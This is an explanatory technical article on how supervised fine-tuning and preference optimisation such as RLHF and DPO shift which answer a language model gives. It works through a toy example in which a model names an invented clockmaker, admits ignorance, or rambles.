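# How preference optimisation and supervised fine-tuning change which answer a language model gives

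## How a language model chooses an answer

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, most of it from the internet, and then train it further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Much of this further training uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies a target answer to each prompt, and training raises the probability of that answer. In preference optimisation, the model is trained on judgements that one answer is better than another. Both methods change which answer a user is likely to see, but not necessarily in the same way. The difference matters most when a model can already give a good answer but usually gives a bad one.

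A model does not hold a stock of finished answers. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. "Choosing" an answer means this repeated draw and nothing more. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, set out in their survey of the field:

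p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer. The formula gives every possible answer some probability, which is tiny for a long answer even when each token is likely. For example, an answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.005. Logarithms turn the products into sums, which are easier to handle. The log-probability of that answer is 50 × (−0.105), or about −5.3. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely answer.

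Each draw also depends on the tokens already drawn, so a small change early in an answer can change the rest of it. Almost nothing but a name fits after "The clockmaker was", whereas an answer that begins with "I" can still become an admission of ignorance.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a base model, a model that has had only its initial training on general text, who built the clock in a small town's market hall. The name appears nowhere in the training text, so the model can answer correctly only by luck. Its possible answers fall into three groups, each covering all wordings of its kind. In A, the model names an invented person. In B, the answer the trainer wants, it admits that it does not know. In X, it rambles about clocks and market towns, or adds more questions, and never answers. Let the probabilities of A, B and X be 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, figures made up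 for illustration.

Answer X's lead is plausible. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. On a web page, one question may well follow another.

Before any sampling takes place, the model computes a raw score for each option, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

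pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In this formula, zᵢ is the logit of option i, and T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets when sampling. Real logits belong to single tokens, but the arithmetic is the same if each of the three answers is treated as one option. If A and B each have a logit of 0 and X has a logit of 2.08, the exponentials at a temperature of 1 are 1, 1 and about 8. These add up to about 10, which gives the required probabilities of about 10%, 10% and 80%.

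| Answer | Logit | Log-probability (T = 1) | Probability (T = 1) | Probability (T = 0.5) | Probability (T = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, does not know | 0 | −2.30 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| A, invented person | 0 | −2.30 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| X, rambles | 2.08 | −0.22 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high temperature spreads it out. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the top-scoring token at every step. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a temperature of zero for their final evaluations in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* because it did better than higher temperatures.

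Changing the temperature can't put B ahead of A, as the trainer wants. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits divided by T, so temperature can widen or narrow a gap between two options but cannot reverse it. A and B have equal logits, so they stay level in every column. Real software applies temperature token by token, so long answers follow the table only roughly. Putting B ahead requires different logits, which come from a different prompt or further training. Training also has to move the logits far enough. If A had a probability of 0.51 and B had 0.49, the user would still see A every time at zero temperature, so training could make B a good deal more likely without any visible effect.

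Further training changes a model's distribution over answers, and the size of the change is usually measured by the KL divergence. This is the average, over answers drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the first distribution than under the second. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and otherwise its value can depend on which one comes first. If training moved the example to 0.98 for B and 0.01 each for A and X, the divergence would be 2.17 with the new distribution first and 3.51 with the old one first. The second figure is larger because the old distribution gives most of its probability to X, which is eighty times less probable under the new one.

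RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the older form of preference optimisation, computes the divergence with the model in training first and a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, second. It multiplies this divergence by a setting called beta (β) and subtracts the result from the reward the model earns for its answers. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those used to train the reward model, which supplies the reward. Both reasons are sensible in general, but for the clock question the trainer wants the model to nearly collapse onto B, and the penalty pulls it back towards the reference model, which rambles.

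### The order of training

Pretraining comes first and trains the model to predict the next token in large amounts of natural text. In the Stanford course slides *The Post-Training Frontier*, Sharma (2026) places "mid-training" next, on a smaller volume of text from chosen fields. SFT follows, using a small, curated set of prompts and answers, and preference optimisation comes after it. The last stage in many recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks where a program can mark the model's answer by running tests on its code or comparing its result with a known solution. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a pipeline with these last three stages in this order.

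SFT commonly comes before preference optimisation, and *Value Drifts* (2025) gives training stability and better overall performance as the reasons. The clock example suggests a more concrete reason, which is that some SFT on the general form of an answer makes useful comparisons much less rare. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) summarises the standard procedure, in which the model that comes out of SFT writes both of the answers that people compare. If the base model wrote them instead, two independent answers to the clock question would both be rambling in 64% of cases, and only 2% of pairs would set an A against a B, which is the comparison the trainer cares about.

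This sequence comes from work on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues started with a model trained by SFT to summarise Reddit posts. They gathered almost 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model to predict the preferred one, and then trained the summariser to score highly on the reward model. Human judges preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Length explains part of the gap, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries and their scores fell by about 5% when the researchers controlled for length.

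Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general instructions to produce InstructGPT. They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Their labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. This is the failure in answer A, or close to it, but GPT-3 had been through neither SFT nor preference training, so we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed to the improvement. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues simplified the procedure with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

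Later recipes added stages and data. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. In 2025, DeepSeek R1 made reinforcement learning on checkable tasks the main part of the process.

Many pipelines in 2026 train specialist models and then merge them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes SFT, then reinforcement learning on all kinds of task at once, then training more than ten "teachers", each for one field such as software engineering or web search. NVIDIA combines them by having the main model write an answer and the teacher for that field assign a probability to each token. Training then moves the main model's distribution towards the teacher's. This technique is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, where "on-policy" means that the model being trained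 writes the training answers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses twelve teachers and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) only two. Other developers do not use the technique. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, for example, combines its specialists by SFT on their written reasoning, according to Lambert and Timbers (2026) in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*.

Comparisons are now a smaller part of such a pipeline. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, they appear mainly in the training of the chat teacher, where a reward model compares pairs of answers. The teacher for instruction following and factuality is rewarded for abstaining when it is uncertain, which is very close to the trainer's goal of getting answer B. NVIDIA's team adjusted that reward throughout training to balance accuracy against invented answers, since a model that always abstained would invent nothing but be useless.

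### The claim

One appealing account is that target answers add knowledge to a model but are poor at making it prefer one available answer to another, while comparisons shift its preferences but add little knowledge. In the clock question, the model already produces both A and B, so moving it from one to the other only requires a change in preference. Giving the real clockmaker's name requires added knowledge. That name has almost no probability at the start, and a pair of answers sampled from the model will hardly ever contain it. The claim resembles the distinction between a capability, which is what a model can produce under favourable conditions, and a disposition, which is what it tends to produce when simply asked.

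Early papers expressed something like this view. Rafailov and colleagues describe the task as selecting desired behaviour from a model's "very wide *knowledge and abilities*". Their example is a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should be aware of but should not assert in half of its answers. Stiennon and colleagues had already complained that training on human-written targets does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking one synonym over another. These passages explain why the researchers turned to comparisons, but they do not test whether training on target answers fails to select the desired behaviour.

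Current practice only partly fits the view that new abilities come from training on target answers. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, a short SFT phase teaches formats and tool-call syntax and introduces the first reasoning behaviour. Reinforcement learning then develops the capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with that view. (Like training on human comparisons, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works by scoring answers the model has produced.) *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* uses SFT much more broadly, for the full range of reasoning and agent tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SFT can either bring new behaviour within reach or reshape existing behaviour, and that preference optimisation on a fixed set of pairs usually does the latter.

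Simple arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt the strong form of the claim. Probabilities add up to one, so if training on B as a target raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.95, A's probability can be at most 0.05, even though no one marked A as wrong. A smaller rise might not lower A's probability at all, since B could reach 0.50 by taking probability only from X.

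## What training on a single target answer teaches

SFT adjusts a model so as to lower its cross-entropy loss. For one prompt and one target answer, this loss is the negative log-probability of the target:

L = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

A target with a probability of 0.10 has a loss of 2.30, and the loss reaches zero only when the target's probability reaches one. At each step the training software calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each adjustable number in the model. It then moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If the logits themselves were the adjustable numbers, one step would change them by these amounts:

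Δz = η × (1 − p) for the target

Δz = −η × p for each rival

Each training step raises the target's logit and lowers each rival's logit in proportion to that rival's current probability, so the most likely rival falls furthest. These changes shrink as the target's probability approaches one.

The SFT loss depends on the rival answers as well as the target, because the softmax divides by a total that includes every option. Papers on preference training sometimes describe SFT as if it left the rivals alone. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024), which introduced the training method of that name, argues that cross-entropy has "no mechanisms to penalize rejected responses", because only the target's log-probability appears in the formula. But suppose a model has a separate adjustable logit for each of three answers, whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One SFT step on the second answer, with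 η set to 1, changes the logits by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1, and the probabilities become about 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09. The first answer loses nearly half its probability, although nobody marked it as bad.

An answer's probability can rise even when training lowers its logit. In the clock question, B (admitting ignorance) and A (naming an invented person) each start with a probability of 0.10, and X (rambling) starts at 0.80. With separate logits, one training step on B lowers A's logit by 0.1 and X's by 0.8. Because X's logit falls so much more, A's probability rises to 0.13. For a small step, a rival's probability falls only if the target's and the rival's probabilities add up to more than the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. Here the two probabilities add up to 0.20, and the squares add up to 0.66. By the third step, A's probability has fallen to 0.08.

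### Why similar answers rise together

A language model computes all its logits from the same parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so a change to them that makes one answer more likely tends to make similar answers more likely too.

Two made-up features can show the effect. The first marks a short, direct reply to the question, and the second marks an admission of ignorance rather than a name. B has the features (1, 0.2), A has (1, −0.2) and X has (0, 0). Each answer's logit is its starting value plus a weighted sum of its features. Training can adjust only the two weights, which start at zero. The step on the weights equals the features of the target, B, minus the average features of the model's current answers, so it is (1, 0.2) − (0.2, 0) = (0.8, 0.2). This step raises B's logit by 0.84 and A's by 0.76.

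| Answer | Start | Separate logits, 1 step | Separate logits, 10 steps | Shared features, 1 step | Shared features, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, does not know | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| A, invented person | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| X, rambles | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

With separate logits, one step makes B 2.7 times as likely as A. With shared features, B is only 1.08 times as likely, because most of the step goes into the feature A and B share. A's probability keeps rising for about six steps, to 0.32, and takes about sixty steps to fall back to 0.10. Once X's probability is near zero, the shared feature can no longer lower the loss much, and training separates A from B through the small second feature. A larger second feature would speed this up, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to make predictions about any actual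 model.

### What happens to rejected answers in practice

In a pilot experiment, Hong and colleagues trained OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired assistant replies in which people have marked the better one. SFT used only the chosen replies, but the researchers also tracked the log-probability of the rejected ones. Both log-probabilities rose together, and the rejected replies were sometimes more likely than the chosen ones. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a penalty, but the gradient does contain one, so shared parameters are the better explanation. Both replies in a pair are dialogue on the same subject, and a model fresh from pretraining has to learn that whole style of writing. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also points out that the chosen reply may be only the better of two weak candidates.

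The same pattern appeared in a model 200 times larger that had already been trained to chat. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of several thousand school mathematics problems. They labelled solutions with the right final answer as chosen and the rest as rejected. SFT on the chosen solutions alone made the rejected solutions more likely as well, and the two log-probabilities stayed close together. SFT on the dataset's human-written solutions left a slightly wider gap, but barely made the model's own correct solutions more likely.

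Yet accuracy on new problems rose from 55.6% to 65.2% after SFT on the chosen solutions. A model can give fewer wrong answers overall even as a particular set of wrong solutions becomes more probable, since wrong solutions that nobody tracked may have lost more probability. Pang and colleagues suspect that the rise in the rejected solutions' probability still limited accuracy, because a loss that combined SFT with comparisons lowered that probability and reached 73.1%. The comparison term doesn't explain the whole gain, as DPO without the SFT term reached only 61.8%.

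The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tracks answer probabilities throughout SFT in models of 410 million to about 3 billion parameters. Its experiments trained on 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or a similar dataset, UltraFeedback, and measured the probabilities of several kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. The target became steadily more likely. Rewordings of it first became more likely and then less likely, as A does in the two-feature example, whereas ungrammatical strings became less likely throughout. The thesis explains the rise and fall of the rewordings by two opposing effects. Training on the target raises the probability of similar answers, but it also lowers the probability of every answer other than the target, because probabilities must add up to one. As the target's probability levels off, the first effect weakens and the second outweighs it.

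The probability of one kind of answer, the target of a different training prompt, never started to fall. It rose both because the answer resembled the current prompt's target and because the model was also trained to give it for its own prompt. The thesis offers this as a possible reason why SFT can make some invented answers more common. For example, if the training data also included a question about who made another town's clock, that maker's name could become a likelier answer to the market-hall question.

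Results on computer code look less troubling for SFT. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on preferred programs and report that confidence in the preferred program rose while confidence in the others fell. They attribute the fall to the rule that probabilities must add up to one. But that rule limits only the total for the other answers, so the result must also depend on how similar the programs were and how long training lasted.

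### What one target leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pushes down a rival answer according to its probability, regardless of its quality. Suppose the target is "I don't know who built it". "Nobody seems to have recorded the builder" is just as acceptable, but SFT pushes it down as much as an invented name if the two are equally probable and share equally little with the target. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe the ordinary target as "one-hot", meaning that it gives the shown token a probability of one and every other token zero. They object that the shown token is rarely the only valid continuation. A one-hot target also doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another.

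A target answer also doesn't show which of its features matter. The trainer may want the model to admit ignorance and not care how it words the admission, but the loss covers both. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, using a simple mathematical model with two possible meanings and several wordings of each, just as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all give the same answer to a sum. SFT fits the teacher's preferred wording along with the meaning. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the right meaning leaves the wordings balanced if they started that way.

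In this model, a learned preference for certain wordings can even make the answer wrong. The model outputs the single highest-scoring wording, so a strongly favoured wording of a wrong answer can beat every wording of the right one. Liang and colleagues prove that SFT on a second task can therefore introduce errors on the first, even when the model starts with perfect accuracy and every demonstration is correct. The proof requires the teacher's preference among wordings to be stronger for one meaning than for the other, and the prompts of the second task to be off-centre in a particular sense. The supporting evidence comes from simulations of the same simple model, so how much forgetting this causes in a large language model is unknown.

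SFT also does little to target the errors a particular model tends to make. Suppose the model's usual invented answer begins "I believe it was". Training on "I don't know who built it" raises the probability of the first token, "I", which the two answers share. At the second token, it raises the probability of "don't" and lowers that of "believe". The choice between B and A is made at this position, yet the remaining tokens of the target count just as much in the loss. SFT also never trains on what follows "I believe", unless the trainer uses the model's own samples as targets, because at every position the software feeds the model the target's earlier tokens, regardless of what the model would have written. As a result, when the model later writes freely, it can arrive at text unlike anything it was trained to continue, and its answers get worse, which Stiennon and colleagues list among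 the faults of SFT.

### Covering every demonstration

Real SFT data come from many writers, and they don't all answer well. Averaged over the demonstrations, the loss has two parts, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) sets out:

average loss = entropy of the demonstrations + KL(demonstrations ‖ model)

The entropy measures how varied the demonstrations are, and training cannot change it. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the forward KL divergence, which takes the demonstrations as its first argument and the model as its second. RLHF's penalty uses the opposite order, with the model first.

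Suppose 100 people write answers to the clock question, and 90 admit ignorance (B) while 10 invent a name (A). The loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.90 and A 0.10. If the model cut A to 0.001 and gave the rest to B, the forward KL would rise from zero to 0.37, and it would grow without limit as A approached zero. The reverse KL, which puts the model's distribution first, would stay below 0.105 however small A became. SFT therefore teaches the model to give each answer as often as people did, whether or not the answer is right.

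Stiennon and colleagues had noticed this incentive to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones, and their results on summaries are consistent with it. Labellers gave a perfect overall score to 23% of the human-written summaries, 20% of those from a supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters, and 45% of those from a model of the same size trained on human feedback. The supervised model nearly matched the people it copied, which is about as well as SFT could be expected to do.

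A model that covers all the demonstrations usually gives probability to other texts too. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the need to give every training text some probability also spreads probability to texts that nobody wrote, filling the gaps between examples. Without this spreading, a model could only recite, but it can also move probability from B to A. In a small experiment in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, training on target tokens alone flattened a model's predictions over a 16-token vocabulary. This flattening is expected under the forward KL, because the experiment drew its targets evenly from all 16 tokens.

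The opposite order, with the model first, favours concentrating on some demonstrated answers and dropping others. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics, notes that this may be preferable when a trainer wants to copy some aspects of the demonstrations and discard others. This order requires more computation because the model must generate answers during training. It also doesn't identify the good answers by itself. If 90 demonstrations gave invented names and 10 admitted ignorance, it would favour the names. A trainer who can recognise the bad demonstrations can more simply delete them before SFT.

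### When target answers set a preference well

SFT can still set a preference. Enough training on B must eventually make A unlikely, but trainers rarely go that far with long answers, because the model would then be reciting a fixed text. Yin and colleagues experimented with six kinds of coding preference and conclude that SFT alone is enough where tests can verify a best answer, as with correctness and security. SFT followed by DPO did better on efficiency, complexity and conciseness, where a program better than the target may exist.

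A single-token answer comes close to having its own logit. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses this case for a model in which only the last layer is trained. That layer has separate weights for each token in the vocabulary, and both candidate tokens follow the same prompt, so a step that raises one can lower the other. If the two options are "yes" and "no" and together have almost all the probability, the condition given earlier holds and the rival answer's probability falls at once. Multiple-choice questions on political opinions, such as those in the OpinionQA survey set, have the same form. In a real model, training also changes the earlier layers, which the two tokens share, but no later tokens dilute the deciding token's share of the loss.

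Varied targets help with longer answers. If a thousand targets on a thousand subjects all admit ignorance in different words, the training updates towards particular words largely cancel, while those towards admitting ignorance add up. An experiment in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) suggests that behaviour learned in this way can carry over to new subjects. The model, Mistral-7B, had to follow a preference that the user had stated earlier in the conversation. The researchers first reminded it of the preference and collected its replies. They then used these replies as SFT targets without the reminder, placing up to ten unrelated turns between the preference and the question. After training on 80% of the topics, the model followed users' preferences on the remaining 20% better than the previous best method, which retrieved relevant parts of the conversation. The training used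 no rejected answers. However, the model had already followed the preferences when reminded, so the researchers knew that it was capable of doing so.

### Changing the target

Instead of adding comparisons, some researchers change the distribution that SFT aims at. Xie and colleagues describe many of these methods with one formula for the target at each token:

Q = γ × (all probability on the shown token) + (1 − γ) × (a distribution over alternatives)

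Each training step changes an option's logit by η × (Q − p), where η is the step size and Q and p are the option's target and current probabilities. The target gives the shown token a weight γ, between zero and one. Ordinary SFT sets γ to one. Label smoothing, an older technique, sets γ slightly lower and spreads the remaining weight evenly over the vocabulary.

It matters a good deal which alternatives to the target answer keep some probability. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) examines rewarding a model for varied output while it learns the targets. The reward raises the probability of very unlikely tokens, and the model in the paper's example starts to write nonsense. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead uses a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting distribution. The penalty can be computed in either order, and forward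 KL, which puts the original model first, gave consistently better results than reverse KL on two medical benchmarks and a general one.

Other methods multiply the loss on each token by the model's probability for it, because a token with a very low probability may be a poor target. In the formula, γ is then that probability and the alternative is the model's current distribution, which adds nothing to the update. Xie and colleagues object that a low probability may equally mean that the model has yet to learn something. If B is treated as a single token with a probability of 0.10, the weighting cuts the first step towards it to a tenth of its size, even though B is the answer the trainer wants.

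Their own method, Target-SFT, keeps this weighting but takes the alternatives from a blend of the model and a stronger teacher model. Suppose the teacher gives B 0.90, A 0.02 and X 0.08. An even blend, made by multiplying the two models' probabilities, taking square roots and rescaling, gives about 0.50, 0.07 and 0.42. A tenth of the weight still goes to the shown answer, so the first target is 0.55 for B, 0.07 for A and 0.38 for X. With separate logits, a unit step would lower A's logit by 0.03, compared with 0.10 under ordinary SFT. The softer target therefore pushes the unwanted answer down less, but it carries information about the teacher's probability for A relative to B and X, which a single written answer cannot do.

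Target-SFT did better than the alternatives in all ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset that Xie and colleagues tried. *SoFT* (2026) is a later proposal for soft targets, also meant to improve generalisation. Higher accuracy on reasoning problems doesn't show that a method can make a model choose B over A. A teacher can pass on that choice only if it already favours B.

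## What training on comparisons teaches

A preference pair records which of two answers somebody liked better, but not by how much. Most methods for learning from such pairs assume that every answer has a hidden score, called its reward, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, makes this exact:

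P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, it wins 95% of the time.

A reward model is trained to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over pairs of answers. This loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to the clock question would not change the model's predictions about which answer is preferred. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this shift would not change the best language model under the RLHF objective either. Comparisons therefore rank the answers to a prompt without establishing that any of them is good.

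### From rewards to probabilities

RLHF trains the language model to maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The model in training is p, the reference model is p_ref, and the average runs over answers that p writes. The exact solution takes only a few lines of algebra. The KL divergence is also an average over p's answers, so the objective equals the average of r(y) − β log(p(y) / p_ref(y)). Now define a new distribution:

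p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the sum of p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(p*(y) / p_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective leaves:

β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

Training cannot change the first term. The second is zero when p equals p* and negative otherwise, so p* is the best possible model.

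This solution reweights the answers that the reference model already gives. The odds between two answers are their odds under the reference model times exp(reward gap / β). With a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.5, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4. Suppose the reward in the clock question is 1 for B (admitting ignorance) and 0 for both A (naming an invented person) and X (rambling). The best model then gives B a probability of 0.45, A 0.06 and X 0.49, compared with 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 under the reference model. It scores 0.25 on the objective, and the reference model scores 0.10. A model that gave B a probability of 0.98 would score −0.10, because the penalty for moving so far from the reference model would exceed the extra reward. If the reward for X were −1 instead of 0, the best model would give B a probability of 0.78.

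Multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but the real clockmaker's name might have a probability of one in a billion. A large enough reward would in theory still make that name common, but RLHF scores only the answers that the model samples. The model would have to generate roughly a billion answers to produce the name once.

Training directly on pairs has the same limit, since the name has to appear in a pair. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of an answer outside the range of the preference data. That can't be exactly true of a real model, because training also changes the probabilities of answers that nobody compared, through shared parameters. But nothing in the data directs those changes towards the right name.

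Both KL terms in the derivation are reverse KL, which limits the penalty for dropping an answer. For example, a model that wrote only B would have a reverse KL of 0.80 from p*. If training stops early or the model cannot match p*, the model may therefore lose some diversity by dropping acceptable answers. The direction of the KL would not matter for a model that matched p* exactly, because forward and reverse KL would both be zero. SFT and RLHF would still produce different distributions, because SFT trains the model towards the distribution of the demonstrations and RLHF trains it towards a reweighted version of its own starting distribution.

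### Removing the reward model

DPO relies on the rearranged formula for the reward, r(y) = β log(p*(y) / p_ref(y)) + β log Z. Nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, and β log Z is the same in both, so it cancels. Replacing p* with the model in training gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β × m)

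m = log(p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected))

The margin, m, measures how much more strongly the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. Training usually starts from the reference model itself, where the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. Each step moves the parameters by:

η × β × σ(−βm) × [gradient of log p(chosen) − gradient of log p(rejected)]

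The bracket is an SFT step on the chosen answer minus an SFT step on the rejected one. The weight in front of it, σ(−βm), starts at 0.5 and falls as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model's output could degenerate. With a β of 0.1, the weight falls slowly. It is still 0.27 at a margin of 10, where the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one 22,000 times more strongly than the reference model does. The weight never reaches zero, so a pair that always carries the same label contributes to the gradient for as long as training lasts.

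If each answer has a separate logit, the two SFT steps differ only in which answer's logit gets an extra unit. Subtracting the rejected answer's step from the chosen answer's cancels everything else, so the chosen answer's logit rises by one unit, the rejected answer's falls by one unit, and the other logits don't change.

### The clock question again

When answers share features, a comparison also cancels whatever the two answers have in common. In the two-feature example, B (1, 0.2) and A (1, −0.2) share the first feature, a short, direct reply, and X has neither feature. B minus A is (0, 0.4), so the comparison doesn't change the weight on the first feature. Adding this difference to the weights raises B's logit by 0.08, lowers A's by 0.08 and leaves X's unchanged.

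The table compares this with SFT on B. For simplicity, every comparison step has the same size, although DPO's weight would shrink later steps.

| Training | B, does not know | A, invented person | X, rambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 SFT step | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 1 comparison step | 0.108 | 0.092 | 0.80 |
| 20 SFT steps | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 20 comparison steps | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
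| 10 SFT steps, then 10 comparison steps | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

After twenty comparison steps, B is about 25 times as likely as A, but the model still rambles most of the time. Twenty SFT steps nearly eliminate the rambling but leave B only about three times as likely as A. Ten steps of each give the best result, which is one reason SFT usually comes first. A trainer could also compare B with X, but their difference is (1, 0.2), so a step in that direction would raise A along with B, much as SFT does.

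### When raters disagree

Real labels conflict. Suppose raters compare A and B many times, and a share q of them prefer B. If m now stands for the margin of B over A, the average DPO loss is:

−q log σ(βm) − (1 − q) log σ(−βm)

Its slope with respect to m is β × (σ(βm) − q), which is zero when σ(βm) equals q. The best margin is therefore:

m = ln(q / (1 − q)) / β

The margin is a shift in log-odds from the reference model. When raters split evenly, the best shift is zero. When 90% prefer B and β is 0.1, the best shift is about 22, which multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of B by 3.5 billion. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derive the same formula for RLHF and DPO in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*.

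SFT, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce the share q found in its target answers, whatever the model's starting probabilities. The next table shows B's share of the combined probability of A and B, for β = 0.5.

| Share for B in the data | After SFT, from any start | After preference training, starting at 50% | After preference training, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
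| 60% | 60% | 69% | 2% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 45% |

When β is small, preference training makes a model favour the majority's answer more strongly than the raters do, but it also preserves the starting model's tendencies where raters are divided. A trainer therefore has a reason to use SFT if the model should reflect a real division of opinion, and to use comparisons if it should give the majority's answer nearly every time, provided that the starting model doesn't favour the minority's answer too strongly.

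These are optimum values, and training usually stops before it reaches them. Chen and colleagues point out that the vast majority of preference datasets either used one rater per pair or published only the combined verdict, so the data don't show how much raters disagreed. For such a pair, q is 1 in the data and the optimum margin is infinite. Similar pairs with opposite labels can still limit each other's margins, because training on them changes the same parameters.

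Labels combined across users can favour the answer with the lower average reward. Suppose 60% of users prefer B by a reward gap of 2, and the other 40% prefer A by a gap of 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B wins 54% of comparisons, but A has the higher average reward because the minority's preference is twice as strong. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, when users differ in this way, no algorithm can reliably recover the ranking by average reward without knowing which labels came from which type of user.

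DPO still has a definite optimum when people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, Pan and colleagues show that the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to:

p_ref(y) × (frequency among chosen answers / frequency among rejected answers)^(1/β)

An answer that appears equally often among the chosen and rejected answers keeps the weight the reference model gave it. If most pairs compare two rambling answers, training does little to correct rambling in general, however many pairs the trainer collects.

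### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin. A model can widen it by making the chosen answer more likely, or by making both answers less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. In the DPO training described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the likelihoods of both answers fell consistently while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen answers were of high quality.

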